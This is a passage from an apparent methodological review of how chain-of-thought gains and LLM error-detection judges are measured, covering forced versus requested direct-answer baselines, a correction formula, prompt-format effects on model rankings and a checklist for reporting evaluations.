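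| CoT gain over requested answers | 38.8 | 40.4 |

Chain-of-thought prompting gained the Llama model 20 points more than the Mistral model when compared with forced answers, but slightly less when compared with requested answers. The Llama model's requested answers already included much of the benefit of reasoning. The Mistral model almost never reasoned without being asked, so its gain was nearly the same in both comparisons.

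Changing only the baseline reversed which of two models gained more in about a fifth of all pairs of the 29 models (21% on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard). Few of these reversals came from prompt wording, since switching between two random templates with the same baseline reversed only 4% to 8% of pairs. The reversals were not all near-ties either. On MATH-500, the two models' gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines in 314 pairs, and 50 of those pairs reversed.

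Reversals were about as common within a family as between families, with 21% to 28% of same-family pairs reversing, depending on the benchmark. The amount of spontaneous reasoning also varies within families, so a model's family is a poor predictor of it. Among the six larger models, 9 of 45 comparisons reversed, which suggests that reversals don't disappear as models get larger.

Qwen4-Max had the highest accuracy of all 36 models on both mathematics sets. On MATH-500, 79% of its requested direct answers were long. Its CoT gain was 2.7 points over requested direct answers (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) and 16.0 points over forced ones (12.5 to 19.5). The smaller gain understates how much Qwen4-Max benefits from written reasoning, because the model was already reasoning in most of its requested "direct" answers.

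### Correcting the gain

Ariel and colleagues propose a simple correction. Let C be a model's accuracy with CoT, F its forced accuracy and R its requested accuracy. Suppose that its long requested answers are as accurate as CoT answers and its short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then its requested accuracy is a mixture of the two:

R = wC + (1 − w)F

The gain over the requested baseline is C − R. Substituting for R gives

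C − R = C − wC − (1 − w)F = (1 − w)(C − F)

The right-hand side is the corrected gain, which is the share of answers that stayed short multiplied by the forced-baseline gain. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, it is 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. For Llama-3.1-70B on GSM8K, it is 0.586 × 60.6 = 35.5 points, compared with the measured 38.8.

The assumption behind the formula is only roughly true. Across the 29 models on MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for CoT answers and 17.7% for forced answers on the same questions. The long answers therefore gave about 70% of the benefit of CoT. If they give a share k of that benefit, the factor becomes 1 − kw, so the simple version tends to correct too much. The formula also does not account for models reasoning unasked more often on harder questions.

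Even so, the correction removed most of the disagreement on MATH-500. The corrected forced-baseline gain ordered 24 of 406 pairs differently from the measured requested-baseline gain, down from 84 without the correction. On GSM8K, the correction reduced the number from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only with content scoring.

This matters to a team that uses such gains to decide which models should run with CoT. Ariel and colleagues simulated a team that can use CoT for only a third of its models and asks the rest for the answer alone. On MATH-500, choosing by forced-baseline gains lost 13.2 points per chosen model relative to the best possible choice, compared with 0.8 when choosing by corrected gains.

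The correction failed on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Its answers are often long names, so a long reply usually isn't a sign of reasoning. Only 20% of replies over 16 tokens contained reasoning. CoT also added little there, with a median gain of 0.7 points over forced answers, so small differences were enough to reorder the models. The two baselines ordered 84 of 406 model pairs differently, and the corrected gain ordered 88 pairs differently from the requested-baseline gain.

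### Why five examples both helped and hurt

The measured effect of examples also depended on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues placed five GSM8K problems, with answers but no reasoning, before the test problem. Accuracy fell by 5.67 points on average when the prompt requested the answer, and rose by 2.87 points when the researchers forced the answer.

This happened because the examples nearly stopped spontaneous reasoning, cutting w from 43.7% to 4.0%. With requested answers, the models copied the style of the examples and lost the benefit of working the problem out. With forced answers, they couldn't reason with or without examples, so the examples had only their small benefit. An evaluator who saw only the 5.67-point loss might conclude that the examples confused the models.

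On BIG-Bench Hard, five examples raised requested accuracy by 21.72 points with strict scoring but by only 1.42 points with content scoring. Most of the strict-scoring gain came from teaching models to put their answers in the box, just as examples taught Qwen to write hash signs in the GSM8K experiments. In error-finding, examples that end in a bare "FLAWED" or "SOUND" might also discourage a model from checking the work.

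### Do strong or weak models gain more?

Published findings conflict on which models benefit most from chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. Wei and colleagues suggested that it helps most when the problem needs several steps, the model is large, and, without CoT, larger models do little better than smaller ones. Ariel and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 report by Meincke and colleagues, which found that CoT mainly helps models that don't reason unprompted, often older or smaller ones.

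The two studies used different baselines. Wei and colleagues compared CoT with examples that gave answers without reasoning, which nearly stop current models from reasoning spontaneously. Meincke and colleagues asked for the answer alone or simply posed the question, which leaves a model free to reason. Ariel and colleagues tested how much this difference matters by measuring how CoT gain changes with a model's direct accuracy. The table shows how many points of CoT gain are added for each extra point of direct accuracy.

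| Benchmark | Against requested answers | Against forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.32 | +0.34 |
| MATH-500 | +0.03 | +1.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | +0.33 | +0.82 |

On MATH-500, stronger models clearly gain more when the baseline is forced answers, but that advantage nearly disappears when the baseline is requested answers. On GSM8K the trend reverses, although neither slope is clearly different from zero. The corrected gain accounted for 79% to 102% of the difference between the two slopes, so most of that difference came from long answers in the baseline.

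The effect of model size is less consistent. Ariel and colleagues studied eight series of models, with only size varying within each series. On MATH-500, the gain from CoT rose with size in seven series when measured against requested answers and in four when measured against forced answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rose with size in six and eight series, respectively. The claim that CoT harms the smallest models rarely held under either baseline.

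Both published claims could therefore be right about what they measured. Stronger models tend to gain more from CoT when the baseline is no written reasoning at all, but a user who simply asks for the answer already gets much of that gain. Real changes between the models of 2022 and 2025 may also explain part of the conflict, and this experiment can't separate their effect from that of the different baselines.

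### Counting spontaneous reasoning in verdicts

None of the four benchmarks tests error-finding. The models solved problems or answered questions, mostly giving their answers in a box, and all the questions were in English. Lei and colleagues' low rates on yes-or-no questions suggest that models explain less when asked for a one-word verdict.

But models write out reasoning more often when the verdict depends on a calculation. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers as checks of a proposed answer, for example "Proposed answer: 50. Is it correct?" With built-in reasoning off and no instruction to withhold its working, Qwen3-32B wrote out reasoning in 37% of its replies, compared with 87% for the original questions and 90% when it had to produce the answer itself. Checking a multi-step solution could plausibly prompt more reasoning than checking one number.

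Spontaneous reasoning can't be the whole explanation for differences between models on verdicts. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, had small models judge whether answers to mathematics, science and general questions were correct. Each judge saw the reference answer and gave its verdict either within 10 tokens or after reasoning at length. The short limit leaves almost no room for reasoning, yet the effect of reasoning still varied in size and direction:

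| Judge | Quick verdict | Reasoned verdict | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 65.5% | +22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.8% | 83.7% | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.7% | 76.9% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5% | 86.6% | +9.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% | +8.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% | 87.9% | −1.6 |
| Phi-4 | 89.6% | 87.2% | −2.4 |

Among the 13 judges that gave both quick and reasoned verdicts, accuracy on quick verdicts was a better predictor than model family of whether reasoning helped or hurt. Six of the seven judges below 85% improved with reasoning, while five of the six above 85% got worse and the sixth gained 0.25 points. But the task was easier than error-finding, because a judge with the reference answer only had to compare two answers. The quick prompt also told judges to look only at the final answer, so the two conditions differed in more than length.

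To repeat the count of w on real error-finding, an evaluator would need to run the same flawed and sound items under three conditions: a prompt asking for a one-word verdict, the same prompt with the reply already begun ("Verdict:") and cut off after a few tokens, and a CoT prompt. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) is a useful starting point. Its direct prompt asks for a yes or no within 30 tokens, while its reasoning version gives the judge up to 256 tokens to think, then asks for the verdict in a second prompt. A tighter limit on the direct prompt would be safer, because 30 tokens is still enough for a short calculation.

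The evaluator should count only the text before the verdict, because an explanation that comes afterwards can't have changed the verdict. If the task also asks for a description of the error, as on HotpotQA, length is no longer a useful sign of reasoning. A person or another model then has to read a sample of replies to check for actual reasoning. This needn't be expensive, as Ariel and colleagues spent $12.64 to have a model read the answers. A small sample is also enough to estimate w on mathematics, where the values from just 50 questions had a correlation of 0.99 with those from all the questions.

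Unasked reasoning should be counted separately for flawed and sound items. The invented judge from earlier flagged 60% of flawed items and 20% of sound ones without reasoning, and 80% and 40% with it. Suppose it reasons unasked on 70% of the flawed items, perhaps because something looks odd, but on only 30% of the sound ones. Its requested recall would be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%, and its false-alarm rate 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20% = 26%. On a balanced test, its requested accuracy would be 74%, compared with 70% for both forced answers and CoT. CoT would then seem to lower accuracy by 4 points against the requested baseline but leave it unchanged against the forced one. The correction works for recall and the false-alarm rate, but it can't be applied directly to F1, which isn't an average over items.

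Forcing a verdict by starting the model's reply has problems of its own. When Lei and colleagues did this with four models, average accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 83.9% to 74.7%. Formatting could explain roughly 6 of the 9 points, because about 28% of DeepSeek's yes-or-no replies had no usable answer in the box the researchers had opened and were counted as wrong. One Qwen model tested by Ariel and colleagues did better on MATH-500 when the researchers started its reply, scoring 50.7% compared with 36.2% when it was asked for an answer, although it rarely reasoned unasked. Comparing forced verdicts with short requested verdicts on the same items would show whether starting the reply changes a judge's behaviour.

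This test can't be run on some models. Lei and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash out of the forced condition because they couldn't confirm that evaluators can write the start of those models' replies. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers can no longer be used with reasoning turned off. Such a model may do a lot of hidden reasoning before a one-word verdict, so the length of the visible reply doesn't show how much it reasoned. The evaluator would have to use the provider's count of reasoning tokens, if there is one.

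## How should prompt format be reported so that comparisons between models are fair?

When Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023, it published a chart showing them beating OpenAI's GPT-4 on almost every benchmark. Gizmodo's *Gemini is better than anything OpenAI has on deck* quotes Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, as saying that Gemini was the first AI model to outperform human experts on the MMLU exam. On a later version of its web page, Google listed scores of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, the largest model, 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for GPT-4. It noted that evaluations of earlier models had used different prompting techniques.

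GPT-4's 86.4% came from a prompt with five solved examples. Gemini Ultra's 90.0% came from Google's uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought, in which the model writes 32 CoT answers to each question. If enough of them agree, the majority answer counts. Otherwise, the model uses one greedy answer, which it writes by always taking the most likely next word. Google tuned the required level of agreement separately for each model on a validation set. Its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), also gives GPT-4's score with this method. The scores with five examples appear in *Gemini vs. GPT4*, a forum post by patrickvonplaten that collects the companies' own figures.

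| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| One greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| 32 CoT answers | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| 32 CoT answers with the greedy fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 |

The ranking changes with the prompting method. GPT-4 leads with three of the methods, and Gemini Ultra leads only with the one that Google devised, by 2.7 points instead of the 3.6 on Google's page. The abstract of *Gemini* calls Gemini Ultra the first model to reach human-expert performance on MMLU, but it passes the experts' 89.8% with only one method, and by 0.2 points. The 90.0% is a valid result for a system that answers each question 32 times, but somebody who asks once should expect about 84%.

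### Small choices that reorder error-finders

Error-finding studies rarely compare such different methods, but less visible choices can also change which model scores highest. Recchia and colleagues gave five models the same basic template for the FindTheFlaws datasets, with instructions to break the problem down, check each step, and write their reasoning between two tags before giving a verdict. For o3-mini, a reasoning model, they removed the tagged sections because of restrictions on asking that model for its chain of thought.

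This was a sensible change, since o3-mini reasons anyway. But the paper prints only the full template, so a reader can't tell whether o3-mini still got the advice to look for subtle errors, common mistakes and edge cases. On GPQA Diamond Plus, a set of 191 hard science questions, each with a sound and a flawed solution, o3-mini had an accuracy of 75.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 75.1%. With different prompts, a gap that small doesn't show which model is better.

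The choice of positive class matters more. Recchia and colleagues calculated F1 with "correct" as the positive class, so their score measures how well a model recognises correct solutions. The table compares two models that received the same prompt on GPQA Diamond Plus. Recall, the false-alarm rate, d' (sensitivity) and the second F1 are recalculated from the published rates.

| Measure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
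|---|---|---|
| F1, "sound" as positive (published) | 0.531 | 0.691 |
| F1, "flawed" as positive | 0.742 | 0.715 |
| Accuracy | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| Recall | 96% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 62% | 34% |
| d' | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Flawed solutions where it named the right error | 53% | 41% |

GPT-4o is far ahead of Claude on the published F1, but Claude is slightly ahead on F1 with "flawed" as the positive class. Claude was better at telling flawed solutions from sound ones and at naming the error, but it flagged so many sound solutions that GPT-4o had the higher accuracy. A reader who sees only one of these scores can't work out the others.

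Missing replies can also change how models rank. Recchia and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes failed to produce a well-formatted reply, and they excluded those items. On their programming set, this removed 20 of 633 programs, 18 of which were flawed. GPT-4o's recall was 57.9% on the remaining programs. It would be 54.6% if the missing flawed programs counted as misses, and 60.3% if they counted as catches.

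The paper mentions formatting trouble only for GPT-4o, but other models also have missing items. In the set about Lojban, a constructed language, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has scores for 962 sentences, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B have scores for 1,054. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the best published accuracy, 83.7%. If every missing sentence counted as wrong for every model, its accuracy would drop to 76.4% and it would rank fourth of five, behind o3-mini (79.6%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (79.2%) and GPT-4o (76.9%). That is the harshest way to count, and the paper doesn't explain why the sentences are missing. Because missing replies can affect the ranking this much, a report needs to count them for each model.

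### The verdict a model never gave

An evaluator who keeps unreadable replies has to decide how to score them. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested models on 3,234 answers to mathematics, coding and factual questions, half of them correct. (Their benchmark shares the name CriticBench with Lin and colleagues' separate set of 3,825 answers.) Their program searched each reply for "Judgment" followed by "correct" or "incorrect", and recorded "correct" when it found neither.

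Luo and colleagues say that this was rare. Where it isn't, the rule makes a model look lenient and, on a balanced test, pulls its accuracy towards 50%. The size of the distortion depends on the rule and on the share of flawed items. Suppose a judge catches 80% of flawed items and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones, but 10% of its replies are unreadable:

| Rule for unreadable replies | Accuracy, 50% of items flawed | Accuracy, 85% of items flawed |
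|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80% | 80% |
| Count as "sound" | 77% | 73.5% |
| Count as "flawed" | 77% | 80.5% |
| Count as wrong | 72% | 72% |

The judge's readable verdicts are the same throughout, but its score ranges from 72% to 80.5%. Two papers that use different rules could report scores this far apart for the same model.

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) used a third rule, which was to search the whole reply for a phrase such as "contains an error" or "contains no error", because weaker models often didn't put the verdict at the end. Replies with neither phrase were marked invalid. This rule finds verdicts that a stricter search would miss, but it could misread a reply that says "I will check whether the response contains an error" and then finds none. Kamoi and colleagues released all their models' replies, so anyone can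 rescore them with a different rule.

### How much the wording matters

Kamoi and colleagues also measured the effect of wording directly. Their benchmark, ReaLMistake, has 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three tasks: inventing mathematics problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and spotting questions that can't be answered. Experts labeled whether each response contained an error. Twelve models judged the responses with four prompts. All four asked for an explanation before the verdict, so they were zero-shot CoT prompts.

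The four prompts combined two wordings with two orders of the answer options. One wording asked the model to detect errors, and the other asked whether the response was valid. Both defined an error the same way. Recall averaged 16.9 points higher when the prompt asked the model to detect errors. Reversing the answer options changed recall by an average of 16.0 points with one wording and 27.2 with the other. These effects varied widely across models and tasks, with standard deviations of 20 to 24 points. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were less sensitive than the other models. Precision didn't change in any consistent way.

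The paper's main text reports higher recall with the "error" option first, but a figure in the appendix shows higher recall with "no error" first, so only the size of the effect is usable. The appendix prints two of the four prompts in full, but a reader still can't tell which label in the results belongs to which order.

Kamoi and colleagues then added four human-written checking steps to one prompt, telling the model to read the input and the response, check every requirement with an explanation, and choose a verdict. The paper concludes that the steps brought no consistent improvement, which is true on average, but their effect on several models was very consistent. F1 rose for Gemma 7B on all six sets of responses (three tasks, with two models writing the responses) and fell for Llama 2 13B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on all six. Across the 72 combinations of model and set, F1 rose in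 27 and fell in 44. On the mathematics problems GPT-4 invented, F1 rose by 17.0 points for Gemma and fell by 29.4 for Gemini, so adding the steps changed the gap between the two models by 46 points.

A prompt can also change which kinds of error a judge finds. *Critical or Compliant?* tested a model on contradictions and invented details, as well as omissions, in written reasoning about moral questions. The table gives the share of each kind that the model found with each of three prompts.

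| Prompt | False alarms on sound reasoning | Omissions | Contradictions | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is an error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Also defines the three kinds | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also directs the model to missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

The definitions raised detection of contradictions by 23 points and of invented details by 17 without increasing false alarms, so they helped with every kind of error. The paper, however, describes detection of contradictions and invented details as largely insensitive to the prompt. The third prompt found more omissions but produced more false alarms, and it was worse at finding the other two kinds of error. For contradictions, d' fell from 2.9 with the definitions to 0.9 with the third prompt.

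With effects this large, a report has to state which prompt produced its main result, and the paper is inconsistent about this. It reports that six models found between 30% and 68% of omissions. One passage attributes these results to the prompt with definitions, but the appendix and the list of limitations attribute them to the generic prompt. If the models had only the generic prompt, they might find far more omissions when given definitions, but if they already had definitions, their weakness is more serious. A repeat test in the paper doesn't show which prompt was used, because its 28.4% for omissions is similar to the generic prompt's result and its 100% for contradictions is similar to the result from the prompt with definitions.

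### One prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each

If the prompt affects models differently, evaluators can either give every model the same prompt or look for the prompt that suits each model best. Researchers disagree about which is fairer.

Using the same prompt for every model takes little work, is easy to repeat, and prevents researchers from favouring a model by working harder on its prompt. Luo and colleagues used one few-shot CoT prompt for all their models. Some of these models had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, and they argue that a prompt without examples may underestimate such models. But examples can lower the scores of models that already reason well, as the GSM8K experiments showed, so a format chosen to be fair to one kind of model can be unfair to another. Sometimes it is also impossible to use identical text for every model, as with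 o3-mini.

The argument for comparing models using each one's best prompt is that people who deploy a model will adapt the prompt to it. If a judge fails because of one badly chosen phrase, they can quickly change the phrase, so the judge's score with it is weak evidence of how useful the judge is. Under this view, Gemini 1.0 Pro's losses with the checking steps are a reason to drop the steps for that model, not to avoid the model.

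Choosing the highest-scoring of several prompts can inflate a model's score. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 75%, and an evaluator tries each on 200 items. Each score has a standard error of about 3.1 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 4.7 points too high on average, and the best of two about 1.7. A developer who tries ten prompts on its own model and two on a rival's would therefore gain about 3 points without having a better model. The real bias is usually smaller, because prompts tested on the same items tend to fail on the same ones. An evaluator can remove it by choosing the prompt on separate items, as Google did when choosing its agreement thresholds, and should try the same number of prompts for each model.

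A score with one fixed prompt measures how a model does with that prompt, which may happen to suit it, while a score with the best prompt shows what a careful team can get from the model. The average over several reasonable prompts comes closest to how the model will do with a prompt that somebody else writes. Kamoi and colleagues use this average for their main results, and Ariel and colleagues did the same with 24 templates.

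Which score matters therefore depends on the decision. A company choosing a judge for one task needs the best-prompt score, because it will tune its prompt. A public ranking should give the average, since its readers will write their own prompts. A fair comparison should report both scores, which takes little extra work once an evaluator has run several templates. If the two scores rank the models differently, that difference is also worth reporting.

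### What to report

The following list covers the choices that changed results in the studies above. Most items take a line or two.

- The full prompt, word for word, including any system prompt and any change made for one model. If there are several prompts, each result should state which one produced it.
- The worked examples, if any, with their verdicts, kinds of error and order. An evaluator should also say where they came from, because examples taken from a model's past mistakes can shift its verdict threshold.
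- The exact model version, the reasoning setting, and the number of answers per item. In Recchia and colleagues' paper, the model that grades descriptions of errors is called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the identifier beside the name belongs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- How the direct answer was obtained, if the report gives a CoT gain. This means saying whether the baseline was requested or forced, and what share of the requested replies were long enough to contain reasoning.
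- The extraction rule, the verdict recorded when the rule finds nothing, and the number of unreadable replies for flawed and sound items separately. One rule gave Qwen2.5-7B 3.0% on GSM8K and another gave it 86.9% for the same replies.
- The base rate, meaning the share of flawed items, and what a judge that flags everything would score. The base rate alone can reverse which of two prompts looks better.
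- Recall and the false-alarm rate, and the positive class of any F1. On GPT-4's claim-checking responses in ReaLMistake, Llama 2 70B had an F1 of 69.9 and an older GPT-4 version had 12.7. But Llama flagged 83% of the flawed responses and about 85% of the sound ones, so it couldn't tell them apart, while GPT-4 flagged 7% and none.
- The score for each of several templates, their average, and the score of each model's best template, chosen on separate items from the same number of candidates.
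- A confidence interval for the difference between the models, calculated on the same items.

The last item needs some explanation. Most papers that report uncertainty give an interval for each model, as Recchia and colleagues do. But two judges tend to succeed on the same easy items and fail on the same hard ones, and those items say nothing about which judge is better. A paired interval uses only the items on which they differ. Let g be the number of items that only the second judge gets right, h the number that only the first gets right, and n the total. Then

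difference = (g − h) / n

standard error = √(g + h − (g − h)²/n) / n

and the 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the test includes a sound and a flawed solution to each problem, the two aren't independent, so the evaluator should resample whole problems instead of using the formula. Recchia and colleagues resampled in groups for this reason.

### The list filled in for two invented judges

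Suppose an evaluator compares two invented models, X and Y, on 400 solutions to school mathematics problems. Y has built-in reasoning that users can turn off. The report could look like this:

| Item | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | X-2, temperature 0, one answer per item | Y-4, temperature 0, one answer per item |
| Built-in reasoning | None | Off |
| Prompt | Four zero-shot CoT templates, printed in full (two wordings, two orders of SOUND and FLAWED) | The same four |
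| Examples | None | None |
| Extraction rule | Last SOUND or FLAWED in the reply; if neither appears, the verdict counts as wrong | The same |
| Unreadable replies | 0.5% | 6% |
| Base rate | 200 of 400 flawed; flagging everything gives 50% accuracy | The same |
| Recall | 84% | 76% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 14% |
| d' and c | 1.5 and −0.2 | 1.8 and +0.2 |
| Accuracy with each template | 76, 78, 79, 75% | 87, 83, 80, 74% |
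| Average accuracy | 77% | 81% |
| Best template, chosen on 200 other solutions | 79% (third) | 87% (first) |
| Direct answer, requested | 69% | 72% |
| Direct answer, forced | 69% | 64% |
| Requested replies over 16 tokens | 3% | 45% |
| Y minus X, average accuracy | | +4 points (95% interval 0.6 to 7.4) |

Y is 4 points more accurate on average, but its lead depends on the template. The lead was 11, 5, 1 and −1 points with the four templates, and 8 points with the best template for each model. The interval of 0.6 to 7.4 for the average lead accounts for the chance of drawing different solutions, but not the chance of writing different templates. If these four are a fair sample of the prompts that people might write, the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 12. To claim that Y is better with prompts in general, the evaluator would need more templates, and more solutions wouldn't help much.

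The results on the second template show why pairing matters. Y got 332 solutions right and X got 312, a lead of 5 points. Suppose only Y was right on 42 solutions and only X on 22. The paired standard error is then √(64 − 1)/400, or 2.0 points, and the interval runs from 1.1 to 8.9. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to −0.5 to 10.5, which includes zero, so the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the test had found no difference.

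Readers can also use the table to work out accuracy for other base rates. Y is more accurate than X when fewer than two-thirds of the solutions are flawed. If 85% were flawed, X would score 82% and Y 77.5%.

Leaving out Y's unreadable replies would raise its average accuracy to 86% and its lead to almost 9 points. Someone who fixes the format, for example by using a second prompt to ask for the verdict, should expect to get part of that gain.

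Compared with the direct-answer rows, CoT raised X's accuracy by 8 points, whether the direct answers were requested or forced. It raised Y's by 17 points over forced answers and by 9 over requested ones, many of which probably already contained reasoning.
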